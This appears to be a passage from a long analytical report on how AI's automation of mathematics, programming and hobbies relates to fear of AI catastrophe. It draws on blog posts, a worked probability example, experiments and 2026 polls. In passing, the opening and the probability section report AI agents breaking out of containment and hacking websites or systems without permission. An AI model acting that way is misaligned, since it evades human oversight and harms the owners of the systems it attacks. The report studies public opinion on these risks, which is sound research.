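Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, came closest to treating AI's success in his field as a warning of catastrophe. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) said that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed it was time to panic if AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and if AI solved major mathematical problems. When he wrote the post on 15 September 2026, he thought both had happened. An OpenAI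 model had just helped settle a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. Aaronson concluded that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation, and that he himself had been wrong.

He was worried about work too. He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem, and he had no idea what careers to suggest to his graduate students. When he put his children to bed, he felt "in the pit of my stomach" that he could not picture their future. He drew both conclusions from the same news, but did not argue that one danger made the other more likely. Some of that news, about the hacking agents, had nothing to do with mathematics, so we can't tell from the post how afraid he would have been if AI had only solved equations.

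Aaronson's later posts allow a rough comparison of his views before and after AI reached his own field. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he reports that their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked".

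Aaronson thought she was probably feeling every emotion at once. She could take some comfort in having always believed the conjecture, and everyone else in the field was in the same position. In the text messages he quotes, she called part of the proof "alien craziness", but she also imagined a heavenly future for mathematicians with creative ideas. She did not mention any danger to humanity.

A month later, a start-up used AI to prove a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), he listed his feelings as satisfaction at having been right, awe, disappointment that people had not got there first, and tiredness from trying to keep up with so many discoveries. The list does not include fear, although his fear should have risen if losing one's own problem to AI makes catastrophe more believable.

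It was back within two weeks. On 20 November Anthropic's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, published that day, Aaronson (2026) described a recent conversation with Moshkovitz about a water leak at home. When he told her that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months, she answered, "We should still fix the leak."

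Anthropic and OpenAI then settled another central question in Aaronson's field, about which calculations are hard. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he described a "terrifying rollercoaster" and hoped his children would be glad to live in the world at the bottom. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he said the past week was how he had always imagined the start of a singularity, meaning AI progress so fast that it transforms the world. He hoped it would affect only mathematics.

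His fear seems to have depended more on how fast AI was advancing than on whether it had solved his own problem. But this evidence comes from one man's blog posts, and the one about his conjecture was mostly a technical explanation. He had also announced a course on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI do what people intend, so he already knew the arguments about catastrophe.

Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, described how OpenAI solved one of his favourite problems. He had spent a couple of years on it as a graduate student and proved a partial result in 2016. In July 2026 he tried OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on the rest, without much progress. A few weeks later OpenAI had a proof. Yuen was excited to see what else AI could teach him, but he asked what would be left once it had answered his handful of favourite questions. He ended with a concern about control, which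 is a long way from predicting disaster. He said mathematicians would have to "keep a leash on" such systems and make sure people could understand them.

Mark Braverman of Princeton University is more hopeful in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). He accepts that machines can now produce proofs in bulk, but warns that resignation spreads among mathematicians. He thinks their training has given them the judgement to decide which questions matter. He also wants many people with mathematical training throughout government and industry, because nobody can govern machines while deferring blindly to what they produce. He therefore sees the risk of losing control as a reason to keep training mathematicians. A student who agreed with him could become more worried about losing control of machines but less inclined to see a mathematical career as pointless.

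David Bessis, who left mathematical research and founded a machine-learning company, was worried about mathematics itself. In the subtitle of *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) warns that AI could destroy mathematics "and barely touch it". The essay opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces understanding, not just theorems. On that view, AI could supply all the theorems anyone wanted and still leave most of the real work undone.

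### Programmers and hobbyists

Fernando Borretti is the clearest example of a programmer whose thoughts about work led him to fear catastrophe. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), he says he used to expect people to find new jobs after AGI, as they had after earlier waves of automation. Even the prospect of no jobs did not bother him. He had recently spent a period out of work reading, writing code and seeing friends, and a lifetime on a basic income sounded similar.

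He changed his mind when he began to think about how little political power people would have if nobody needed their work, as in the argument for gradual disempowerment. His views on AI alignment and control had also changed, so the economic argument was only part of the reason. Still, expecting people in general to lose their work seems to have made him more afraid for humanity, although he had little fear of losing his own.

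Other programmers were worried mainly about their jobs. A magazine feature that 凤凰网 republished in July describes Yu Min, a junior engineer at Amazon in Seattle who by then wrote almost no code by hand. He expected junior programming jobs to disappear on a large scale within three years. Chen Cheng had led a team of more than ten people building AI agents. By the end of March he was the only one left, and he was sure his name was on the next redundancy list. He estimated that about 80 per cent of programmers would lose their jobs.

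Some people mostly lost enjoyment or purpose. In *Grief of a Craftsman*, software engineer suzyahyah (2026) says that work is "not even fun anymore" and describes a "professional existential crisis". In *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?*, Horwath (2026) writes about well-paid office workers who daydream of goat farms because their jobs seem pointless. Horwath calls their angst existential too, but it concerns the point of working, not human survival.

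In *Don't you mean extinct?*, Sanglard (2026) does not become more afraid of either AI job loss or AI catastrophe. Sanglard recounts that when Steven Spielberg chose computer graphics for the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park*, the stop-motion artist Phil Tippett said, "I feel extinct". Sanglard advises programmers to adapt by learning how AI models work and how to code with them, and thinks every generation of programmers has had to do something similar.

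Knowing software well can also lead someone to worry about other dangers. *Who Owns the Machines?*, an essay by a software engineer (Duncan, 2026), dismisses the fear of a rogue superintelligence. Duncan worries more that criminals will use cheap AI to hack badly protected infrastructure, and that a handful of companies will use public fear to keep the technology for themselves.

The closure of decomp.dev in October 2026 shows what can happen when AI takes over a craft that people practise mostly for pleasure. Luke Street ran the website, which tracked people's progress in rebuilding the code of old video games by showing the percentage they had recreated. A single game could take a group of contributors years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that by the time Street closed the site, AI had turned this work into what he called a "hollow numbers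 game".

Street blamed people as well as the technology. According to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, he accepted that AI could speed up the work when people guided and checked it. He objected to "bad actors" who took other people's unfinished projects and completed them with AI, sometimes against those people's wishes. His objection is closer to anger than to fear, and if Lerner and Keltner are right, anger makes dangers seem smaller.

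In these accounts, people describe AI overtaking their craft but don't express fear for humanity. Someone who writes about losing a hobby may also fear extinction and not mention it. People who publish essays about AI are also unusual, and their essays don't show how their views changed compared with those of people whose work AI had not affected.

### What a careful person should conclude

Suppose Leila, a tax adviser, thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI progress is fast. If it is, she puts the chance that AI has automated her field by now at 60 per cent and the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. If it isn't, she puts them at 10 per cent and 1 per cent. Before she learns whether AI has automated her field, her overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7 per cent.

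Then AI automates tax advice. Beforehand, the chance that progress would be fast and her field automated was 18 per cent (0.3 × 0.6), and the chance that progress would be slow and her field automated was 7 per cent (0.7 × 0.1). The probability that progress is fast is now 18/(18 + 7), or 72 per cent. Her estimate of catastrophe should rise to 0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 1%, or about 7.5 per cent.

The table extends the example to more fields, on the assumptions that each is as informative as the first and that, for a given speed of progress, AI's success in one field doesn't affect its chances in another.

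| What Leila has seen AI automate | Chance that progress is fast | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 3.7% |
| Tax advice | 72% | 7.5% |
| A second field | 94% | 9.5% |
| A third field | 99% | 9.9% |

Leila's estimate can never pass 10 per cent, however many fields AI takes over, because that would be her estimate even if she were certain that progress was fast. She learns from automation what AI can do, but not whether people can control it, which is a separate premise in the argument for catastrophe.

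Evidence about whether people can control AI can raise her estimate above that limit. Suppose she reads that AI agents have attacked computer systems without permission, and thinks such news is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Her estimate should rise from 7.5 to almost 20 per cent. Aaronson had both kinds of evidence in September, so he had a better reason to fear catastrophe than someone who has only lost a job.

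How far a person should raise their estimate of catastrophe also depends on how likely they already thought fast progress was. A colleague who gave it only a 5 per cent chance should go from about 1.5 to 3.2 per cent, and one who was already 90 per cent sure of it should go from 9.1 to 9.8. Leila's 30 per cent is close to the starting point that produces the largest rise. People who have followed AI closely and already expect fast progress should therefore change their minds least when it reaches their own profession.

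The kind of work matters too. AI companies can train a model on mathematics more easily than on most other work because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. The game hobbyists could likewise compare their code with the original. AI might therefore have taken over such fields even if its general progress were slow. If Leila were a mathematician and put the chance of that at 30 per cent instead of 10, the automation of her field should raise her estimate of catastrophe to only 5.2 per cent.

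Someone whose field has been automated shouldn't give it extra weight as evidence just because it is hers. If AI had automated a different but equally hard field, she would have learned just as much about AI's abilities. A memorable personal loss may make fast progress easier to imagine, but it isn't additional evidence.

Experts have one good reason to learn more from AI's progress in their own field, because they can tell which achievements are hard. Most people would see a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as one more headline about mathematics, but Moshkovitz knew how long good researchers had failed to find one. Yuen had heard about AI's earlier successes, but he cared deeply about the problems in the August release and knew how much work they had taken. Their expertise gives neither of them special knowledge of whether companies can keep AI under control.

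### When automation is evidence about control

The limit of 10 per cent depends on Leila's assumptions, and what she sees could change them. By "fast", she might mean either steady progress, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, or AI that rapidly improves itself, with a 20 per cent chance. If she thinks steady progress is twice as likely, the average is 10 per cent. But if AI overtakes her field so suddenly that she now thinks self-improvement is twice as likely, the average rises to 15 per cent. Yuen's experience, in which a model failed at a problem a few weeks before OpenAI announced a proof, might have this effect on a careful observer.

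Experts who can't follow what AI does in their own subject may also reasonably doubt that anyone can supervise it elsewhere. Aaronson wrote in October that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results so far, and Moshkovitz found the proof she cared about impossible to read without AI's help.

On the other hand, mathematicians can trust a proof before they understand it. Many of the new results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. This could make Leila more optimistic, because it means people can sometimes verify the work of an AI that knows more than they do. But no comparable program can check whether an AI agent's plan for running a power grid is safe, so the reassurance may not extend far beyond mathematics.

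Gradual disempowerment is the clearest exception, because automation is part of how that catastrophe would happen, but the loss of one profession is only weak evidence of it.

### What happens when people use AI for work

People do not always update as Leila does. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested how seeing for themselves what AI can do affects people. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts and asked them to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a complicated text. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for these tasks and told the other 537 not to.

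Afterwards the researchers asked how likely participants were to lose their jobs to technology within five years, and whether AI "poses a serious threat to humanity". The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI. On average, it had no effect on their fears for their own jobs. It made them about 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

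Among people without a university degree, 6 per cent of those who worked without ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job because someone else had better technological skills, compared with 14 per cent of those who used it. Yet using ChatGPT seems to have made people without degrees less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, a view close to fear of catastrophe. These results come from part of a fairly small sample, and fear of a more skilled colleague isn't quite fear of AI, but they count against the idea that fear of job loss automatically raises fear of catastrophe.

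Participants who used ChatGPT also placed themselves further left and gave more support to government training programmes. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to benefit personally but thought others might lose out. If so, fear for jobs in general may have risen while fear for humanity fell. The researchers did not ask how many jobs participants expected AI to eliminate, so this is a guess.

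The experiment is a poor guide to what Aaronson and Chen went through. ChatGPT helped people write an email in 2023, and the vast majority of those who used it found it useful. Someone may conclude that AI is a tool after spending half an hour with a helpful assistant, but may not after watching AI do in a day what took a team a month. People's reactions may also have changed since then. Gallup found in 2026 that excitement about AI had fallen even among young Americans who used it every day.

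The experiment shows that seeing AI at work can lower fear of catastrophe, at least when the AI is modest and friendly. Some evidence suggests that experience with technology also makes people less worried about their jobs. Haslberger and colleagues cite a multi-country survey in which workers who used computers and similar technology more often were slightly less worried that technology would put their jobs at risk.

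A more recent survey looked at people who expect AI to harm their own industry. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, questioned 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter valued their job mainly for the pay, and the rest mainly for the work itself, the company of other people or status.

Among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those who worked for reasons other than money showed the sharpest increase in political pessimism and were more inclined to think the political system was "rigged". Many mathematicians and hobby programmers presumably belong to this group, since they love the work itself.

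Jacobs was studying politics, but the result suggests another way that fear of job loss could raise fear of catastrophe. A person who decides that the system is rigged may also stop trusting governments to keep dangerous AI under control. Leila's 10 per cent would then go up, even though she had learned nothing new about AI. The survey can't show that fear for one's industry causes the political pessimism, because gloomy people may expect the worst of both their industry and politics.

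### A parallel with the weather

One summer's drought in one county is weak evidence about global warming, though a farmer who has just lived through it may find warming easier to believe in. A climate scientist with a century of worldwide records should hardly change her mind because of that drought. Likewise, a programmer who already knew that AI had overtaken mathematicians should not treat the news about programming as the first sign of fast progress.

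The parallel with climate change is imperfect, because a drought is a small example of what people fear from climate change, whereas an AI that gives good tax advice is not a small example of AI escaping human control. If anything, seeing one's own field automated should raise fear of an AI catastrophe less than experiencing a drought raises fear of climate change.

The effects of weather are also easier to study, because chance largely decides which county has a drought in a given year. Researchers can compare farmers there with similar farmers elsewhere. Such a comparison is harder with AI because it does not reach professions at random. It came early to programming, where many people already knew a lot about AI and may have had strong views on its dangers.

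To find out whether people in occupations more exposed to automation are more likely to expect extinction, a pollster would have to ask about their jobs and their expectations, and adjust for what they already believed about AI. Neither Jacobs nor Haslberger and colleagues designed their studies to answer that question. Economists already score occupations by exposure, so the pollster would only need to record each person's job to measure it.

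OpenAI's October release is closer to a natural experiment. All mathematicians could read the same news about what AI could do, but only some of them saw it solve a problem they had spent years on. Aaronson's conjecture was not among the 372 results, which surprised him. If the researchers whose problems were solved became more afraid of catastrophe than their colleagues, the personal loss would probably explain the difference, since both groups had much the same evidence.

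If mathematicians' estimates of p(doom) typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, the comparison would need roughly 400 people in each group to reliably detect a four-point difference. Braverman puts the whole American community of academic research mathematicians at about 8,000, and it may be hard to find 400 who lost a problem that mattered to them. But it would be easy to start. In December, three theoretical computer scientists were already surveying their colleagues about how a leading conference should adapt to AI, and they could have added a question about extinction.

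## What changes when people are told of catastrophe or imminent AI?

The few experiments on warnings about AI suggest that telling people about a possible catastrophe makes them more afraid of one but no less concerned about present harms. They also suggest that telling people how soon forecasters expect advanced AI makes surprisingly little difference. A burst of warnings from inside AI companies in September 2026 gave pollsters a chance to compare public opinion before and after, but hardly any of their questions match.

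### The distraction claim

Critics of the AI industry made the distraction claim long before the warnings of 2026. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender argued that research and policy should focus on stopping people from using AI to hurt others.

AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that AI companies had a motive to point to future dangers, since doing so could make current ones look small and let companies present themselves as the only people able to control the technology. When Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, politicians were discussing deepfakes and discrimination, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. None of the executives kept to the moratorium, which the article takes as a hint that the call for it had another purpose. But a company that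 stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so a sincere executive might have carried on too.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder argument. It accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects that AGI gets too much attention while existing models already need governing. Someone could agree with that without believing anyone has stopped worrying about jobs.

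*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of catastrophe increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from people whom AI harms today. The release of ChatGPT could have caused both the hype and the talk of catastrophe, and extra investment does not necessarily distract anyone. AI companies also continue to discuss immediate harms in public, because those harms can damage their brands.

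The opposite view is that worries about AI reinforce each other, because a person who learns of one way AI could be dangerous has more reason to take the others seriously. Arvind Narayanan, who expects neither mass unemployment nor catastrophe soon, used to accept the distraction claim. When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments in 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

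### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in 2024 on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times, so that the stories would differ more in content than in tone. One group read five items about existential risks, another five about immediate harms, and a third five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

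In Study 1, 3,000 Americans rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate each harm's likelihood within ten years and its impact separately. Study 3, with 4,800 Americans, used all three measures.

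The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. A dash means the study did not use that measure.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
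| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-step scale. That is a modest effect, but the readers had seen only five headlines. The correction for multiple testing matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four tests of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

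These results are good evidence against a large distraction effect. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, so ratings of immediate harms had plenty of room to fall, but they mostly did not. Based on the Study 3 figures, the catastrophe headlines are unlikely to have lowered the perceived likelihood of immediate harm by more than about 0.2 points out of ten. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

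The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the awkward result. It only just missed significance after correction, and the same measure rose slightly in Study 3. The gap between the two studies is larger than chance would usually produce. British readers may have reacted differently from Americans, but Hoes and Gilardi do not give separate British results in the main text.

### Did fear of catastrophe spread to jobs?

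The small rise in perceived immediate harm is the result most relevant to reinforcement. In Study 3, it was about half as large as the rise in perceived existential harm on both scales, which would be a sizeable spillover if it is real. But on the five-point scale, its p-value went from 0.02 to 0.22 after correction, and on the ten-point scale, the rise was not significant even before correction.

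Job loss was also only one of the immediate harms, alongside others such as bias and misinformation. If a survey averaged four harms, and concern about jobs fell by 0.3 points while concern about each of the other three rose by 0.1, the average would not change. The published averages could therefore hide a fall in concern about job loss in particular, or an unusually large rise.

Readers of the catastrophe headlines also learned that AI is powerful, so they may have rated it as more capable of everything, including taking jobs. If so, belief in AI's power would be a common cause of both fears. Study 3 fits this explanation fairly well, because the catastrophe headlines slightly raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm but had almost no effect on how likely people thought such harm was.

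A comparison with the group that read about AI's benefits could help separate these explanations. Stories of medical breakthroughs also portray AI as powerful, but they aren't frightening. If those stories raised ratings of immediate harm as much as the catastrophe headlines did, fear would probably not be the reason.

Hoes and Gilardi's main analysis covers only the catastrophe headlines, so it can't show whether fear for jobs affects fear of catastrophe. They have published their data, so other researchers could check how the headlines about immediate harms affected fear of catastrophe. Isolating the effect of job loss, though, would probably require a new experiment in which one group reads only about work. The closest existing evidence is the Rockwool Foundation's experiment, in which a politician's warning about jobs hardly changed how often people mentioned other dangers of AI.

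Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought just after reading the headlines. The effects of the Rockwool statements on policy views had vanished two months later, and the effects of five headlines may well fade just as fast. People who read such headlines every week for years could respond differently from people who see them once.

### What governments pay attention to

The public can stay worried about losing jobs to AI while governments neglect the problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from more immediate concerns, but leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

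Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that policy has shifted towards extreme risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. The British government set up a taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, whose mandate centres on extreme and hypothetical dangers. The EU's AI Act regulates present harms but also devotes a section to risks from the most general models.

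These examples show where the rules are strictest, but not what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have protected workers or left AI alone. Narayanan interprets the same executive order the opposite way, as an early case of campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe benefiting from each other. It is hard to choose between the two readings on this evidence, because an order that covers both dangers could be a compromise or a joint success.

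Job loss is also an odd test of the policy version, because governments mostly deal with unemployment through benefits, retraining and employment law, which other departments handle. An AI safety institute that ignores redundancies may be leaving them to the labour ministry.

### Does the predicted date matter?

Many people who reorganised their careers around AI were reacting to a forecast date. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether such dates also influence the wider public, for *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with the year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth received no forecast. Participants then estimated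 when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income.

The nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing work than the distant one did. Together, the three forecasts increased concern about unemployment caused by technology, but they did not change support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is confusing about the effect of nearer dates. According to one passage, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but according to another, only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The paper's abstract does not support a clear effect in either direction.

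The experiment had about 610 people in each group, so it could reliably detect a difference between two dates only if that difference was at least about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. Menon and Zhang can therefore rule out a large effect of the date, but not a small one.

They suggest that the 2060 result arose because a distant forecast seemed more credible. In early 2024, someone who read that AI might replace nurses by 2026 had good reason to doubt it. A nearer date makes a danger more pressing but harder to believe, and the two effects could cancel out. If so, the result may be out of date. An American who reads in December 2026 that AI could automate office work by 2028 has seen far more of what AI can do, and may find the nearer date easier to accept.

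The experiment is also about average adults, many of whom will retire before a date like 2060 or have never thought about AI timelines. The students who left Harvard and MIT had sought out the forecasts and come to believe them. Short timelines could change the lives of the few people who believe them and have little effect on everyone else.

Menon and Zhang asked about work, so their results can't show whether news of imminent AI also raises fear of catastrophe. The same design could test whether belief in fast progress causes both fears if it described AI's abilities without mentioning employment and added a question about human survival.

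### An evening at Harvard

Hearing the case for catastrophe at length can change people's views more than headlines do. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the researcher who no longer saves for retirement, gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned and challenged him for 35 minutes, and audience questions took another 13.

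*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience answered the same questions before and after the event. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, the audience gave a median answer of 50 per cent before the event and 70 per cent after it.

That 20-point jump partly reflects the answer format. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the next one up. The average rose by much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

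The newcomers moved most.

| How much people had already heard | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly how people should respond to an argument, since those who have already heard it learn least from hearing it again. It also suggests that the much-publicised warnings of 2026 should have most affected people who had not thought about the subject before. The fall among the experts is weak evidence because it comes from two people.

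The audience was far from typical, having chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. About half of the 180 or so people present did not complete both audience surveys. If unconvinced people left early, the average change would look too large. There was also no control group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just listened to for an hour, even anonymously.

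Kestin and Soares did not ask about jobs, but such an event could usefully test whether fear of catastrophe spreads to jobs, because a speaker can argue without discussing employment that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Organisers could admit a random half of ticket applicants and ask all applicants a week later about extinction, their own jobs and AI's likely abilities. If attending raised fear for jobs even among people whose view of AI's abilities had not changed, that would be better evidence that the fear spreads than any experiment so far.

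### Before and after September 2026

The public warnings by Jacob Coxon, Dario Amodei and others reached many more people than any experiment did. If fear of catastrophe raises fear of job loss, both fears should have risen after 8 September.

Quinnipiac University found later that month that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55 per cent when the same question was asked in March. If the second poll was about as precise as the first, the true change is between a fall of seven points and a rise of three.

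Expecting harm in daily life is different from expecting job loss, but the two had risen together before. Between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14. If that pattern held, a large jump in job-loss fear in September should have shown up in answers to the daily-life question. Its absence is mild evidence that the warnings did not raise fear for jobs by much. However, this inference relies on a single earlier comparison, and people who expect AI to destroy other people's jobs might not expect harm in their own daily lives.

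The evidence that fear of catastrophe rose is weaker than it looks. The March poll found that 80 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. The later question on human survival produced the same figure, 38 per cent. Many people give the same answer whatever AI danger a pollster names, so they might have expressed concern about survival in March too, had they been asked. The later question asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" survival (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*), and people can easily be somewhat concerned about a mere possibility.

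Other polls give an impression of rising alarm. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain after the warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people and were also concerned about jobs. General concern may well have risen while expectations for daily life stayed the same, because hearing that AI might kill everyone gives people little reason to expect more everyday problems from it.

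### Comparisons that mislead

Filling the gaps would mean combining results from different pollsters. The May figure on the pace of AI comes from YouGov (2026), and the September figure comes from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which reports an AP-NORC poll. The early figure on extinction comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), which describes a survey by the magazine The Argument. The October figure on jobs comes from *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026).

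| Subject | Before the warnings | After the warnings | Apparent change | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, September) | Less alarm | Different pollsters and samples |
| Human extinction | 27% think it likely (Jain, May–June) | 73% are concerned (Quinnipiac University, September) | Far more alarm | One can be concerned about something unlikely |
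| Jobs | 70% expect fewer (Quinnipiac University, March) | "Will create more jobs" scores −30 (Berkowitz, October) | None that anyone can read off | A percentage against a balance of positive and negative answers |

Pollsters' results can differ this much even without any news in between. In October 2025, YouGov found that 53 per cent of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, about twice the share of voters in The Argument's survey the following summer. That difference doesn't show that fear of extinction had halved.

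Wording matters just as much between polls taken in the same month. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll in which 48 per cent agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Quinnipiac's poll offered four options, including slowing down, and only 30 per cent chose to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. People who want slower development will accept a pause if a poll offers nothing milder.

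Publication dates can also mislead. The Pew Research Center published figures on worry about AI and jobs on 16 September, four days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, but as Roser notes, Pew had interviewed people in June. Those figures can't measure the effect of the warnings, which began after the interviews.

The samples also differ in quality. Roser used only surveys that choose people at random, leaving out opt-in polls, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 per cent with a random sample. Opt-in polls can still help track change if the same kind of people keep joining, but a frightening week of news may attract more people who are worried about AI.

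### Did the warnings push jobs aside?

Concern for workers was high in late September, when extinction was all over the news, though it should have been low if the distraction claim were right about the public. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers, so at least six in ten must have considered both that important.

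For their report on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main concern about AI was still the loss of jobs, including his own, and he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. His answer fits the poll, though one interview proves nothing about the public. Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, we also can't rule out that the figure for workers was higher in August, perhaps 85 per cent, and has since fallen.

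People can also care about a danger without making it a priority. In The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two political issues. About 2 per cent did both, since 25 per cent thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. Roughly a third of the voters who ranked AI highly therefore expected extinction, not much more than among voters in general. The rest must have had other reasons, and jobs are an obvious candidate. The expectation of extinction does not seem to have been what made AI a political priority before September, though the numbers are small and rounding could change the fraction a good deal.

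### A change that follows party lines

In the longest record of fear of extinction, concern has risen among liberals but not conservatives, which suggests a cause that has little to do with jobs or the September warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives.

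Conservatives had heard much of the same news about AI's abilities and the same warnings. If either had been enough to raise fear of catastrophe, their figure should have risen too. One possible explanation is that President Trump opposed slowing AI development, so people's view of the danger came to depend partly on their view of him. Another is that liberals became more suspicious of technology companies.

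Fear for jobs may have changed in a similar way. The Pew survey from June found that Democrats had become more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs. Political loyalty could be a common cause of both fears, and neither an anxiety questionnaire nor a question about AI progress would measure it.

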